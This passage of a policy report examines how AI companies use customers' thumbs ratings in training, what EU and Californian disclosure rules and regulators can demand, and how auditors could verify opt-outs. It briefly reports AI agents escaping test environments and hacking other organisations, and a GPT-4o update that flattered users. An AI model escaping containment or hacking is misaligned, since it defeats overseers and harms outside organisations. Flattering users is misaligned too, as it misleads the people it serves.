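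Some newer work is more encouraging. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning improved substantially when they trained with more varied questions about what the model should forget and keep. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) proposes a method designed for feedback that reduces the influence of chosen judgements on the reward model, then fine-tunes the chat model to match. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) still describes current methods as immature.

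*SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning research, warns that unlearning can also give attackers a new way to damage a model, by poisoning the deletion requests. A company could guard against this by removing only ratings it can match to the account making the request, which again requires a rater key. The review also raises the question of whether unlearning might undo some of a model's preference tuning, including its safety training.

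For now, a company that needs to be sure it has removed the ratings' influence should retrain from a checkpoint that was never trained on them. Unlearning is more suitable as a stopgap until the retrained model is ready.

### What rules and standards require

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what providers of general-purpose AI models must include in their technical documentation. This includes the "type and provenance of data", how the provider obtained and selected the data, and the number of data points. The annex doesn't mention ratings, and a provider can comply by describing whole datasets. Providers must also state what the model "is designed to optimise for". A provider that rewards a model for predicted thumbs-up should arguably disclose that here.

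The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes a *Model Documentation Form* that providers can use for this documentation. "User data" is a single tick-box on the form, so a provider that trained on ordinary chats and one that trained only on ratings would tick the same box. An example in the form mentions tuning a model on "a dataset of human preferences" without specifying whether the preferences came from customers or paid annotators. Providers could give these details in their description of how they obtained and selected the data, for which the form recommends 300 words.

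The form's figures for data size wouldn't reveal ratings either. A million rated conversations of 1,000 tokens (word-pieces) each come to a billion tokens. The form's example of a total is 15 trillion tokens, given to two significant figures, so a difference of a billion would be too small to show.

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits companies that sign it to keep old versions of this documentation for ten years after a model's release and to protect them from unintended changes. The documentation could outlast the rated conversations by years, because Anthropic deletes those after five years at most and Google after three. The EU also requires a separate public training summary. Providers must disclose in this summary whether they trained a model on users' interactions with their services, according to the European Commission's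 *General FAQ*.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, includes a control under which an organisation must "define and document a process for recording the provenance of data" in its AI systems, as quoted in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001 and ISO 9001 Can Help*. This covers ratings used in training. But the organisation chooses the process, and could choose one that tracks a million ratings as a single item.

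In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a Generative AI Profile, which is voluntary and so can't require a company to log anything. A more detailed NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), contains voluntary templates for describing datasets. A company that adopts the default template must disclose any personal information it knows a dataset contains. The template recommends describing how the company obtained any consent it needed, and makes describing the chain of custody optional. A company could use the template to describe a set of rated conversations quite well, but couldn't use it to trace individual conversations.

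The GDPR comes closest to requiring a record of an individual click, because a company that relies on consent must be able to prove that each user gave it. This duty does not apply when a company relies on legitimate interests.

### What companies disclose about their own records

Anthropic doesn't say whether it keeps a key that could reconnect de-linked feedback to an account. It probably has something similar for ordinary chats, because it promises not to train future models on deleted chats, and to do that it must be able to match a deleted chat to the de-identified copy in its training systems.

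Google doesn't explain how a Gemini Notebook user could have a rating deleted once the company has disconnected it from the account. Neither company describes a log that connects ratings to datasets and models.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have described such a log either. After rolling back a GPT-4o update, it told the public that the update had used thumbs data, so it had at least some record of what went into it. It is unknown whether OpenAI could have identified the specific ratings used or found a particular user's ratings among them.

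## What companies disclose about the training of each model

Companies keep any log that connects ratings to models private, so outsiders depend on what companies publish about each model. EU law now requires a summary of the training content, and California requires a statement about training data. Developers also usually release a safety report (a system card) with a new model. Several companies have confirmed in these documents that they trained a named model on data from their users. Clear confirmation that a named model learned from ratings is much rarer and has come from an incident report and research papers instead.

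### The EU's two questions about user data

The EU requires providers to publish a summary of their training content using a European Commission template. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies this requirement to every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, so it covers preference tuning.

The part of the template on user data contains two yes-or-no questions:

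- Did the provider train the model on data from users' interactions with that model, such as their prompts?
- Did it train the model on data from users' interactions with its other services or products?

A provider that answers yes must describe the services in general terms and tick the kinds of data involved, such as text or images, but it doesn't have to say how much data it used. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, points out that a provider ticks the same box however much of a source it used, and that nobody outside the company checks the answer.

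Neither question mentions ratings, and a customer's rating could arguably go in either of two sections of the template. It seems to belong here because it is data from a user's interaction. But the template also has a section for other sources, where the Commission's examples include "human generated data through reinforcement learning" and datasets that people labelled for the provider. Paid annotators' judgements clearly go in that section. A provider that isn't sure where to report customers' ratings has to choose the closest fit.

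### Reading the GPT-6 Astra summary

OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on the EU market on 3 September 2026. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before, OpenAI answers "No" on whether it trained the model on users' interactions with the model itself, and "Yes" on whether it used interactions with its other products. It adds that it "may use" interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding assistant, to train its models, "including GPT-6 Astra". This depends on users' settings, their opt-outs and OpenAI's policies.

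The two answers are probably both true, even though people talk to OpenAI's models through ChatGPT. The public had not talked to GPT-6 Astra before its release, so OpenAI had no public conversations with that model to train on. It did have years of ChatGPT conversations with earlier models, and it seems to count those as data from another product.

The dates fit this explanation. The latest collection date that OpenAI gives for Astra's training data is 6 August, four weeks before the release. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) contain the same pair of answers, and the latest collection date in each also falls before that model's release. However, OpenAI doesn't explain its reasoning.

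Maynard takes OpenAI's answers to mean that it used data from its products but "not model-interaction logs". Readers could conclude from this that conversations were excluded, but anyone who types into ChatGPT is interacting with a model, and OpenAI's own description refers to "interactions".

OpenAI answered "Yes" to a past-tense question about a named model, which confirms that it trained GPT-6 Astra on data from people who use its products. It ticked images, audio and video as well as text, so the data wasn't limited to typed messages.

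OpenAI doesn't mention ratings in the summary. It links twice to the help page that warns users about rated conversations, but that page only explains what the company may do. The summary's answers therefore don't show whether OpenAI trained Astra on ratings, how many it used if so, or whether any of the conversations came from people who had opted out of training and then rated an answer.

OpenAI also applies the summary to all later releases of the model. If it trained a later version on ratings of Astra's answers, it would have to change the "No" in the summary to "Yes". But according to the European Commission, providers update their summaries every six months, or sooner if new training data makes a materially significant difference. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, so a similar update today might never appear in a summary.

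### How other companies answer

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 comes closest to disclosing whether ratings are used in training. Anthropic answers "Yes" to both questions and names "thumbs and feedback buttons" as one way chats and coding sessions can enter training. Elsewhere, it lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training content.

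Anthropic hasn't confirmed that thumbs ratings helped to train Opus 5, though they may have. It writes only that rated chats "may be used", and its "Yes" would be accurate even if all the data came from people who had allowed training in their settings. The preference data could have come from paid workers, since the model's system card has a section on crowd workers. Anthropic's consumer terms use "will", which is more definite than the "may" in its account of this finished model.

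Anthropic's answers also suggest that companies interpret the questions differently, so OpenAI's "No" and Anthropic's "Yes" could describe much the same practice. Anthropic dated the summary 23 July 2026, the day it released Opus 5, when the public had barely begun to use the model. It may have counted chats with earlier Claude models as interactions with "the AI model". It may also have counted its employees' use of internal versions, since it says the training data may include material from that use.

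Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google states outright that it uses data from its products, "such as user chats with Gemini Apps", to train AI models. It doesn't specify which models, but the template calls for this description only after a "Yes", so Google has in effect confirmed that user data was used to train the family as a whole. Google also reports using "human-preference data" late in training, but doesn't say whether the preferences came from customers or paid annotators.

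xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, answers "Yes" to both questions in xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). It says that it continuously refines the model on new data, which would explain how conversations with Grok 4.5 could help to train Grok 4.5. Like OpenAI, it then falls back on saying that it "may use" people's interactions.

The company has since changed its name to SpacexAI and updated the summary to cover Grok 4.6. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) states that the extra data for the new version "included anonymized Cursor workflow data", presumably records of people's work in the programming tool Cursor. Neither version of the summary mentions ratings. But the Cursor sentence shows that a company can name a particular kind of user data and the model it went into without revealing much about its methods. A company could disclose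 its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings just as briefly.

Less detail is available for the other companies. Maynard reports that Meta also answers "Yes" on user data, and Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers its Muse Spark model. Mistral's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Ministral 3 3B, a small model, lists "user data" as a source of training text. Microsoft has published many summaries for its Phi and MAI models, but its answers on user data have not been checked.

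A company that uses ratings only through a user-signal model can also disclose them in the template's section on synthetic data, which covers AI feedback in reinforcement learning. The Commission asks about the models that provided the feedback, and about their training data where a provider could otherwise avoid the template's other questions. On a strict reading, a company should disclose a user-signal model trained on thumbs ratings in this section. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpacexAI describe models that generate data there, but none of them mentions a model that scores answers.

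A company that uses ratings only to choose between finished models doesn't have to report them, because it hasn't trained a model on them.

### Who has filed, and the 2027 deadline

In July 2026, Maynard found summaries covering eleven models from seven providers, but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. All three have now filed, and Maynard covered xAI's summary in a later post.

The number of public summaries has grown quickly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and had found only five by 12 January (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that tracks the summaries. The lab had found 39 by 7 August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It has now found 80, and its preliminary analysis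 suggests that another 46 models should have a summary, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash (*GPAI Training Transparency*).

Some of the missing summaries may exist, because there is no official register and companies publish them wherever they like. The lab found OpenAI's through a general help page about the AI Act and found others almost by accident.

The summary for a model released in the EU since 2 August 2025 is due by the day of release, while summaries for older models are due by 2 August 2027. Maynard thought that most of the companies missing in July were waiting for the later date, but that can't explain the absence of Fable 5, Anthropic's flagship at the time, which was far too new to qualify. Google was also late with its summary for Gemini 3 Pro, the first version of which is dated 2 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release. Open Future's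 *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had already criticised major providers for releasing new models in the EU without meeting even the template's modest standard.

OpenAI has until August 2027, the later deadline, to publish a summary for GPT-4o, which was already on the market when the company trained the April 2025 update on thumbs data. OpenAI has discussed the use of ratings more openly for GPT-4o than for its other models. The summary doesn't have to mention thumbs ratings, and it may omit information that OpenAI can't recover without disproportionate effort, as long as OpenAI explains the gaps.

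### How the AI Accountability Lab marks the summaries

The lab gives each summary separate marks for transparency and usefulness. Transparency is how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is. Usefulness is how easily people can find, understand and act on the information.

AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* divides these qualities into 242 checks, each with a weight from 1 to 25. The mark is the weighted total as a percentage of the highest possible total:

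mark = 100 × (sum of weight × result) / (sum of weights)

If a summary had only two checks, with weights of 25 and 1, passing only the heavier one would give a score of 96%. The lab set each weight by judging how important the information is and how much harm its absence would do. It converts the percentages to grades, with 60% earning a C+, 50% a C and 40% a D+.

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives OpenAI's summary 67.59% for transparency, a C+, and 47.52% for usefulness, a D+. OpenAI lost marks mainly for giving general descriptions where the template encourages detail. The lab assessed a version dated 26 June, and OpenAI has since updated the summary.

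| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash (Microsoft) | C+ | C |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
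| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

The best marks went to small developers and public projects, which often have less to disclose about user data. According to Maynard, the developers of three open models, Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3, said they used no user data. The table still shows that a developer can complete the template well.

These marks are a poor guide to how much a company discloses about ratings. Only 14 of the 242 checks concern user data, and a company can do well on them without mentioning thumbs ratings. OpenAI's user-data section for GPT-5.5 scored 74% for transparency. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's section for Opus 5 45%, even though Anthropic names the thumbs buttons and OpenAI doesn't. The lab criticised Anthropic for not listing the services that collected the data, whereas OpenAI names ChatGPT and Codex.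 The criticism is fair, but Anthropic's summary is more informative about ratings.

Both sections scored 100% for correctness, but the score does not confirm that the answers are true. The lab cannot inspect the training data and assumes that a company's answers are correct unless the summary contradicts itself or contrary evidence emerges.

The lab also objects to the word "may". If a company says it may have taken some step, readers can't tell whether it did so for the model in question. Almost everything companies say about user data has the same problem, because when asked whether something happened, they answer "Yes" and then describe what their policies allow.

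### California's training-data law

California's Generative Artificial Intelligence: Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets that covers 12 categories of information, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The law applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022.

OpenAI has posted one statement for all its systems, the *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. It says that OpenAI develops them using, among other sources, "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The summary states this as fact, without a "may", but doesn't name a model. The quoted phrase covers customers and paid trainers alike, so it would include both a customer's thumbs-up and a trainer's carefully graded comparison. OpenAI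 tells readers that they can opt out of training but doesn't mention the exception for ratings.

On a page about its training data, Meta says that labels on the data "might show" things such as sentiment, topic or "human ratings". Meta doesn't explain who gave the ratings, so they could be hearts from Meta AI users or scores from annotators.

xAI wants the courts to strike the law down. It sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, asking for a declaration that the law is unconstitutional and a permanent ban on enforcing it. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI argues that training datasets are trade secrets and are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

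*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes xAI's argument that the law violates the Fifth Amendment, which protects property, by forcing companies to disclose trade secrets, and the First Amendment by compelling speech. Sokhansanj considers the law modest and noted in January that California had not yet enforced it. I have not checked for later rulings.

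About six months after suing, xAI published its EU summary for Grok 4.5. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* describes the summary as reporting all six of the template's categories of sources. The summary shows that xAI can say publicly that it trained on user data. Adding whether that data included ratings would reveal little more about how it builds its models. The summary doesn't defeat xAI's case in California, because the Commission designed the template to protect trade secrets and the Californian law requires different details.

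### System cards

In its California statement, OpenAI refers readers to its system cards for more information. These cards mostly report tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves, and they sometimes describe the training data only very briefly.

In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. A private dataset could be a licensed archive, a set of paid annotations or a collection of rated chats. Anthropic discloses more in the EU template because providers must answer yes or no about user data.

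Companies can revise system cards after publishing them. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and updated it six days later to clarify how it had tested the model's alignment. OpenAI could add a sentence about ratings in the same way.

For its transparency index, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models asks developers to name the five largest sources, by volume, of the product data they used to build a model. Its *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI a zero on this question and quotes a policy passage about users' prompts and Grok's answers. The score is reasonable because the passage only lists what xAI may collect.

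### Confirmation from incidents and research

The clearest statements about ratings are in OpenAI's posts about the GPT-4o update and in the papers on Meta's models by Nie and colleagues and by Han and colleagues, none of which these laws required. Unlike the official summaries, these documents describe what the signal was, where it entered training and what happened next.

OpenAI published its account after a public failure, and Meta's researchers published theirs to present a method. A company that trains a successful model on thumbs ratings in the usual way has neither reason to write about it. The lack of similar statements about other models is therefore only weak evidence that companies didn't train them on ratings. OpenAI has called thumbs ratings a normal part of how it teaches its models, so it may well have used them to train its later models too, but it doesn't confirm this in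 its summaries for those models.

In the table below, "no confirmation" means that the disclosures discussed here don't show whether the company trained on ratings.

| Company | Ratings in training | User data in a named model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Confirmed for the April 2025 GPT-4o update; unmentioned for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Confirmed for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Meta | Confirmed for its AI characters, indirectly, and for experimental Llama versions; not checked for Muse Spark | Confirmed for Muse Spark |
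| Anthropic | No confirmation; thumbs named as a possible source for Claude Opus 5 | Confirmed for Claude Opus 5 |
| Google | No confirmation; preference data of unstated origin in the Gemini 3 Pro family | Confirmed for the Gemini 3 Pro family |
| xAI (now SpacexAI) | No confirmation; unmentioned for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 | Confirmed for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 |
| Mistral | Not checked | Confirmed for Ministral 3 3B |
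| Microsoft | Not checked | Not checked |

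## What regulators and auditors could require

Published documents rarely show whether a company trained a particular model on ratings, but some regulators can already require it to say. The European Commission can question providers under the AI Act, data protection authorities can inspect the personal data a company holds, and the FTC can subpoena documents and has made companies delete models. None of them seems to have asked about thumbs ratings. More specific controls, such as a limit on how many ratings one account can contribute, are still proposals.

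### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 91*, it may ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires and for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the Act's enforcement, because the Commission can't judge a provider without knowing how it trained its model.

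The Commission could use this power to ask about ratings, because providers must state publicly whether they trained on user data and must document where their data came from. For example, OpenAI answered "Yes" on user data for GPT-6 Astra, and the Commission could ask whether that data includes thumbs ratings, and how many. It would have a weaker basis for asking whether a thumbs-down was valid consent, which is a matter for data protection authorities.

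If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the kinds of access the Commission can request, including the model's weights, its source code and the same access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did.

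The list doesn't mention training data, so a company could argue that access to a model doesn't include the rated conversations used to train it. The Commission could reply that the list is open-ended and that some employees can see both. Nobody seems to have tested these arguments, so a request for information under Article 91 looks like the safer way to find out about ratings.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the AI Act's rules, refusing access, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Training on ratings doesn't in itself break the Act, so hiding the practice is more likely to expose a company to a fine than the practice itself.

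The Commission can also order a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the explanatory site artificialintelligenceact.eu. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. An update that flattered users into dangerous decisions might justify this step, but failing to mention ratings in a public summary would not.

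The Commission normally has five years after an infringement to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. Google keeps Gemini feedback for no more than three years. It could therefore delete the conversations before the Commission asks about them, unless it has kept a separate record of what it used.

A company may object that its training methods are trade secrets, as xAI does in its lawsuit against California. That is a fair reason to keep the exact weight it gives to ratings from the public, but not from a regulator. Experts appointed by the European Commission must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must protect business secrets in the documents it collects for proceedings. It can also require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, and may treat the information as not secret if the company doesn't.

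### What the Commission has asked so far

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked leading developers about security and safety, and more than 30 companies about copyright. The Commission also contacted developers that hadn't published a training summary. This could lead more of them to publish one, but it doesn't check whether the answers about user data in existing summaries are true.

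In October, the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents at both companies escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. As of 6 December, it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could follow within weeks, but they would concern the hacking, not user data.

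Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. The whistleblower tool may matter more for ratings, because an employee who worked on a training run knows what the company put into it, while an outsider can cite only a policy that says what the company "may" do.

### Data protection authorities

Article 58 of the GDPR gives national data protection authorities a clearer right to see the data. They can audit a company and obtain any personal data and information they need for their work. They can also order the company to stop using data or erase it. Fines for breaking the basic rules, including those on consent, can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

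Authorities can apply these powers to model training. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later with several changes, including a form that Europeans could use to object to training on their data. In a 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB said that an authority can order a company to erase unlawfully used training data or, if that isn't enough and the order would be proportionate, the model itself.

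Anyone can complain to their data protection authority. If the woman with the hospital letter lived in the EU, she could ask hers to find out whether her conversation was in a training set. The authority could order the company to search, but the search might fail if the company had removed everything that linked the conversation to her.

### The FTC's subpoenas and model-deletion orders

The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026 and has confirmed the subpoenas (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each is more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Most of the reported requests concern security incidents and safeguards, but the FTC also wants marketing materials and documents about privacy policies. It has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives,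 according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

The privacy documents could show whether an opt-out worked as the company told users it would. Nothing in these reports suggests that the FTC has asked about ratings.

If the FTC finds that a company obtained data improperly, it may seek the deletion of models built on that data. It did so with Everalbum, maker of the photo app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition automatically for most users and had kept photos from deactivated accounts after promising to delete them. Everalbum had also used customers' photos to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses, according to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication.

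The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos from deactivated accounts and "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, as quoted in Weil's *FTC orders destruction of algorithms created from unlawfully acquired data*. The company also had to obtain express consent before using face recognition on people's photos, and faced twenty years of reporting and compliance duties.

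In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over Kurbo, a weight-loss app it had marketed to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that WW had collected children's information without their parents' permission. WW agreed to delete the information, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the FTC hadn't accused Kurbo of training algorithms on the data, so there may have been no algorithms to destroy.

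The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar order in December 2023. The FTC had accused it of using face recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for security in its shops for five years, and to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms built from them.

All three companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that contested it. Ratings also play a smaller part in a chat model than customers' photos played in Everalbum's technology, which depended on them. Ratings adjust a model that has already learned from trillions of words. If an order used the phrase "in part" and the FTC applied it literally, a company might have to destroy an entire chat model over a few improperly used ratings.

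A more proportionate order would require the company to delete any user-signal model trained on the ratings and retrain the chat model from an earlier checkpoint. The FTC could write such an order only if the company's records showed which training runs to undo.

### From existing powers to new rules

A regulator could make six specific demands about ratings. It can already obtain part of each one, usually by investigating a single company.

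| Requirement | What a regulator can already do | What would need a new rule |
|---|---|---|
| A statement on ratings for each model | The Commission can ask for one privately | Making every provider publish it |
| Notice at the click | A data protection authority can order a clearer notice in a particular case | A standard notice for all products |
| An opt-out that ratings don't override | A data protection authority can enforce a person's objection | A general ban on the exception |
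| Caps and concentration reports | The Commission can ask for figures relevant to the AI Act | Compulsory caps and regular reports |
| Provenance records | The Commission can ask how a provider obtained its datasets | A traceable record for each rating |
| A test when the weight of ratings changes | The Commission can ask providers of the most capable models how they assess risks | A compulsory test triggered by the change |

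### A statement for each model

A useful statement would replace "may" with what happened. For Chat 7.3, it could read:

> We trained a user-signal model on one to two million thumbs ratings collected from January to March 2026, leaving out ratings from users who had opted out of training. We used the model's score as part of the reward for Chat 7.3. We did not tune Chat 7.3 directly on rated answers.

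The Commission could add a question about ratings to its template for public summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that low-quality summaries may already breach the template and the AI Act, but it would be unfair to blame a provider for omitting information the template doesn't cover.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection here than for details of the training method. The example gives only a range for the number of ratings and leaves out the weight on the predicted score. Meta's researchers have published far more, including the exact weights in their heart experiments. To protect trade secrets, the European Commission already asks for different levels of detail for different types of data, and it could do the same for ratings.

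### Notice and opt-out

The notice should appear before the company stores anything. It should state how much of the conversation the company will receive with the rating and whether the company may train on it. If the user backs out at that point, the company should keep no record of the feedback.

If someone has opted out of training, a company should have to ask them separately before training on one of their conversations, with "no" as the default, because a notice isn't enough.

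Companies would lose some training data. If 20% of raters had opted out and all of them kept refusing, the 12 million weekly ratings estimated earlier would fall to 9.6 million, which is still plenty. More seriously, people who care about privacy would have less influence on the model, but they can make that choice for themselves. Such a rule is workable, since Google already follows one for Workspace users of Gemini Notebook.

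The company should also explain how it applies an opt-out to datasets it has already assembled. The AI Accountability Lab criticised OpenAI's GPT-5.5 summary for not describing how the company uses datasets with opt-outs or keeps them up to date with users' requests.

### Caps and concentration reports

A regulator shouldn't set the same cap on ratings per account for every product. A cap of 5 might suit a consumer chatbot with hundreds of millions of users but discard most of the feedback on a specialist tool with 300 users. A rule could instead require each company to set its own cap, apply it before sampling, and report how much of the remaining influence comes from its most active accounts.

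Companies may object that these reports would help attackers. The cap and the overall figures would help attackers little, but figures for individual subjects could help them more. An attacker who learned that only 500 ratings concerned a certain bank could estimate how few more it might take to outweigh them. Companies should publish the overall figures and give those for individual subjects only to the regulator.

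### Records and a test before release

Companies should keep provenance records for as long as a regulator can act on them. Raters might reasonably object to a permanent log that links them to their conversations, so the company can delete the conversations on schedule and keep only record numbers, keyed rater codes, dates, permissions and training runs. An auditor can then trace a rating through the system without reading the conversation. The rater codes remain personal data while the company can link them to accounts, so it would need to justify how long it keeps them.

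A company should run the pre-release test whenever it changes the ratio between the weight on ratings and the weight on the main reward. As in the business-plan example, it can increase the influence of ratings just by lowering the weight on the main reward. It should also run the test when it replaces its user-signal model, since a new one may favour different answers.

The company would then check for flattery, false claims and poor advice, using measures that don't depend on thumbs ratings. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy after it withdrew the GPT-4o update, but it could drop that promise more easily than it could drop tests required by a regulator.

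Cost is the best argument for treating small developers differently. A company with five engineers can't run the same tests as OpenAI. But a developer that doesn't train on ratings would only need to say so, and a small developer that does train on them could start with a few hundred prompts checked by hand. The EU's template already makes a similar allowance. Most providers must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, while small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower.

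Small developers shouldn't be exempt from caps, however. A cap takes little work to apply, and a product with few honest ratings is easier to manipulate.

### Four tests for an auditor

An auditor could check these rules without relying on the company's own description of its training. Each test needs a different kind of access.

| Test | Access needed | What a pass shows | What a fail shows |
|---|---|---|---|
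| Trace test accounts | Searches of feedback records, datasets and training logs | The company followed its rules for those accounts | Where a particular rule broke down |
| Sample the training data | The exact dataset used, and the opt-out history of the sampled accounts | An upper limit on the rate of violations | At least one violation, and roughly how common they are |
| Train with and without ratings | A second version of the model, and the ability to question both | No measurable harm from ratings in the behaviours tested | Ratings made the model worse, though perhaps without breaking a law |
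| Measure the most active accounts | Each account's total weight under a pseudonym, but no conversations | No small group of accounts dominates | A few accounts do, honestly or otherwise |

### Tracing test accounts

The auditor opens 40 ordinary accounts without telling the company which they are, and opts half of them out of training. In each half, the auditor rates an answer on some accounts, only chats on others, and deletes the conversation afterwards on the rest. Each conversation includes a harmless invented phrase, such as the name of a village that doesn't exist, so the auditor can find the conversation even after the company de-links it from the account.

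Later, the auditor searches the feedback records and training datasets for the phrases. An unrated conversation from an opted-out account should never appear in a training dataset. If it does, the auditor can use the logs to find which step failed to exclude it.

The auditor should also search the full pool of conversations available for training, because the test ratings could be missing from the final dataset by chance. If the company trains on one in 12 ratings, there is an 18% chance that none of 20 test ratings reaches the final dataset.

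This test is good at finding consistent failures, such as the Android app not passing on the opt-out, but poor at finding occasional errors. If the company mishandled 1% of opted-out accounts at random, 20 test accounts would include a mishandled one only 18% of the time.

People in the EU can try a weaker version by asking a company for a copy of their own data, though this can also fail if the company has de-linked the data from their identity.

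### Sampling for opted-out users

To look for rarer errors, the auditor draws random records from a dataset used in training and checks whether each user had opted out when the company collected the conversation. Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 records and finds no violations. If a share p of all the records were violations, the chance of this clean result would be:

(1 − p)^3000

At p = 0.1%, the chance of a clean result is just under 5%. A higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of records checked gives roughly the same limit.

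| Records checked, with no violations | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Violations still possible among a million records |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 100 |

A clean sample doesn't prove that there were no violations. If the auditor found three violations in the sample of 3,000, the best estimate of the rate would be 0.1%, and the upper limit would rise to about 0.26%.

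The violation rate in a training dataset can be low even when the company wrongly used a large share of opted-out users' conversations. Suppose 1,000 of a dataset's million records came from opted-out users, who had only 2,000 conversations that could have been included by mistake. The violation rate is 0.1%, but the company used half of those conversations. The auditor should therefore draw a second sample from opted-out users' conversations and check how many the company trained on.

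The result also depends on what counts as a violation. The current terms for ChatGPT and Claude allow training on conversations that opted-out users have rated, so the auditor would count only their unrated conversations as violations. If ratings didn't override the opt-out, the auditor would count both kinds. Reporting rated and unrated conversations separately would show how much training data comes through the exception for ratings.

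The auditor must choose which records to examine, because a company that chose them could leave out the bad ones. The auditor also needs to confirm that the dataset is the one the company used, and can do so by checking it against a hash saved at the time of training.

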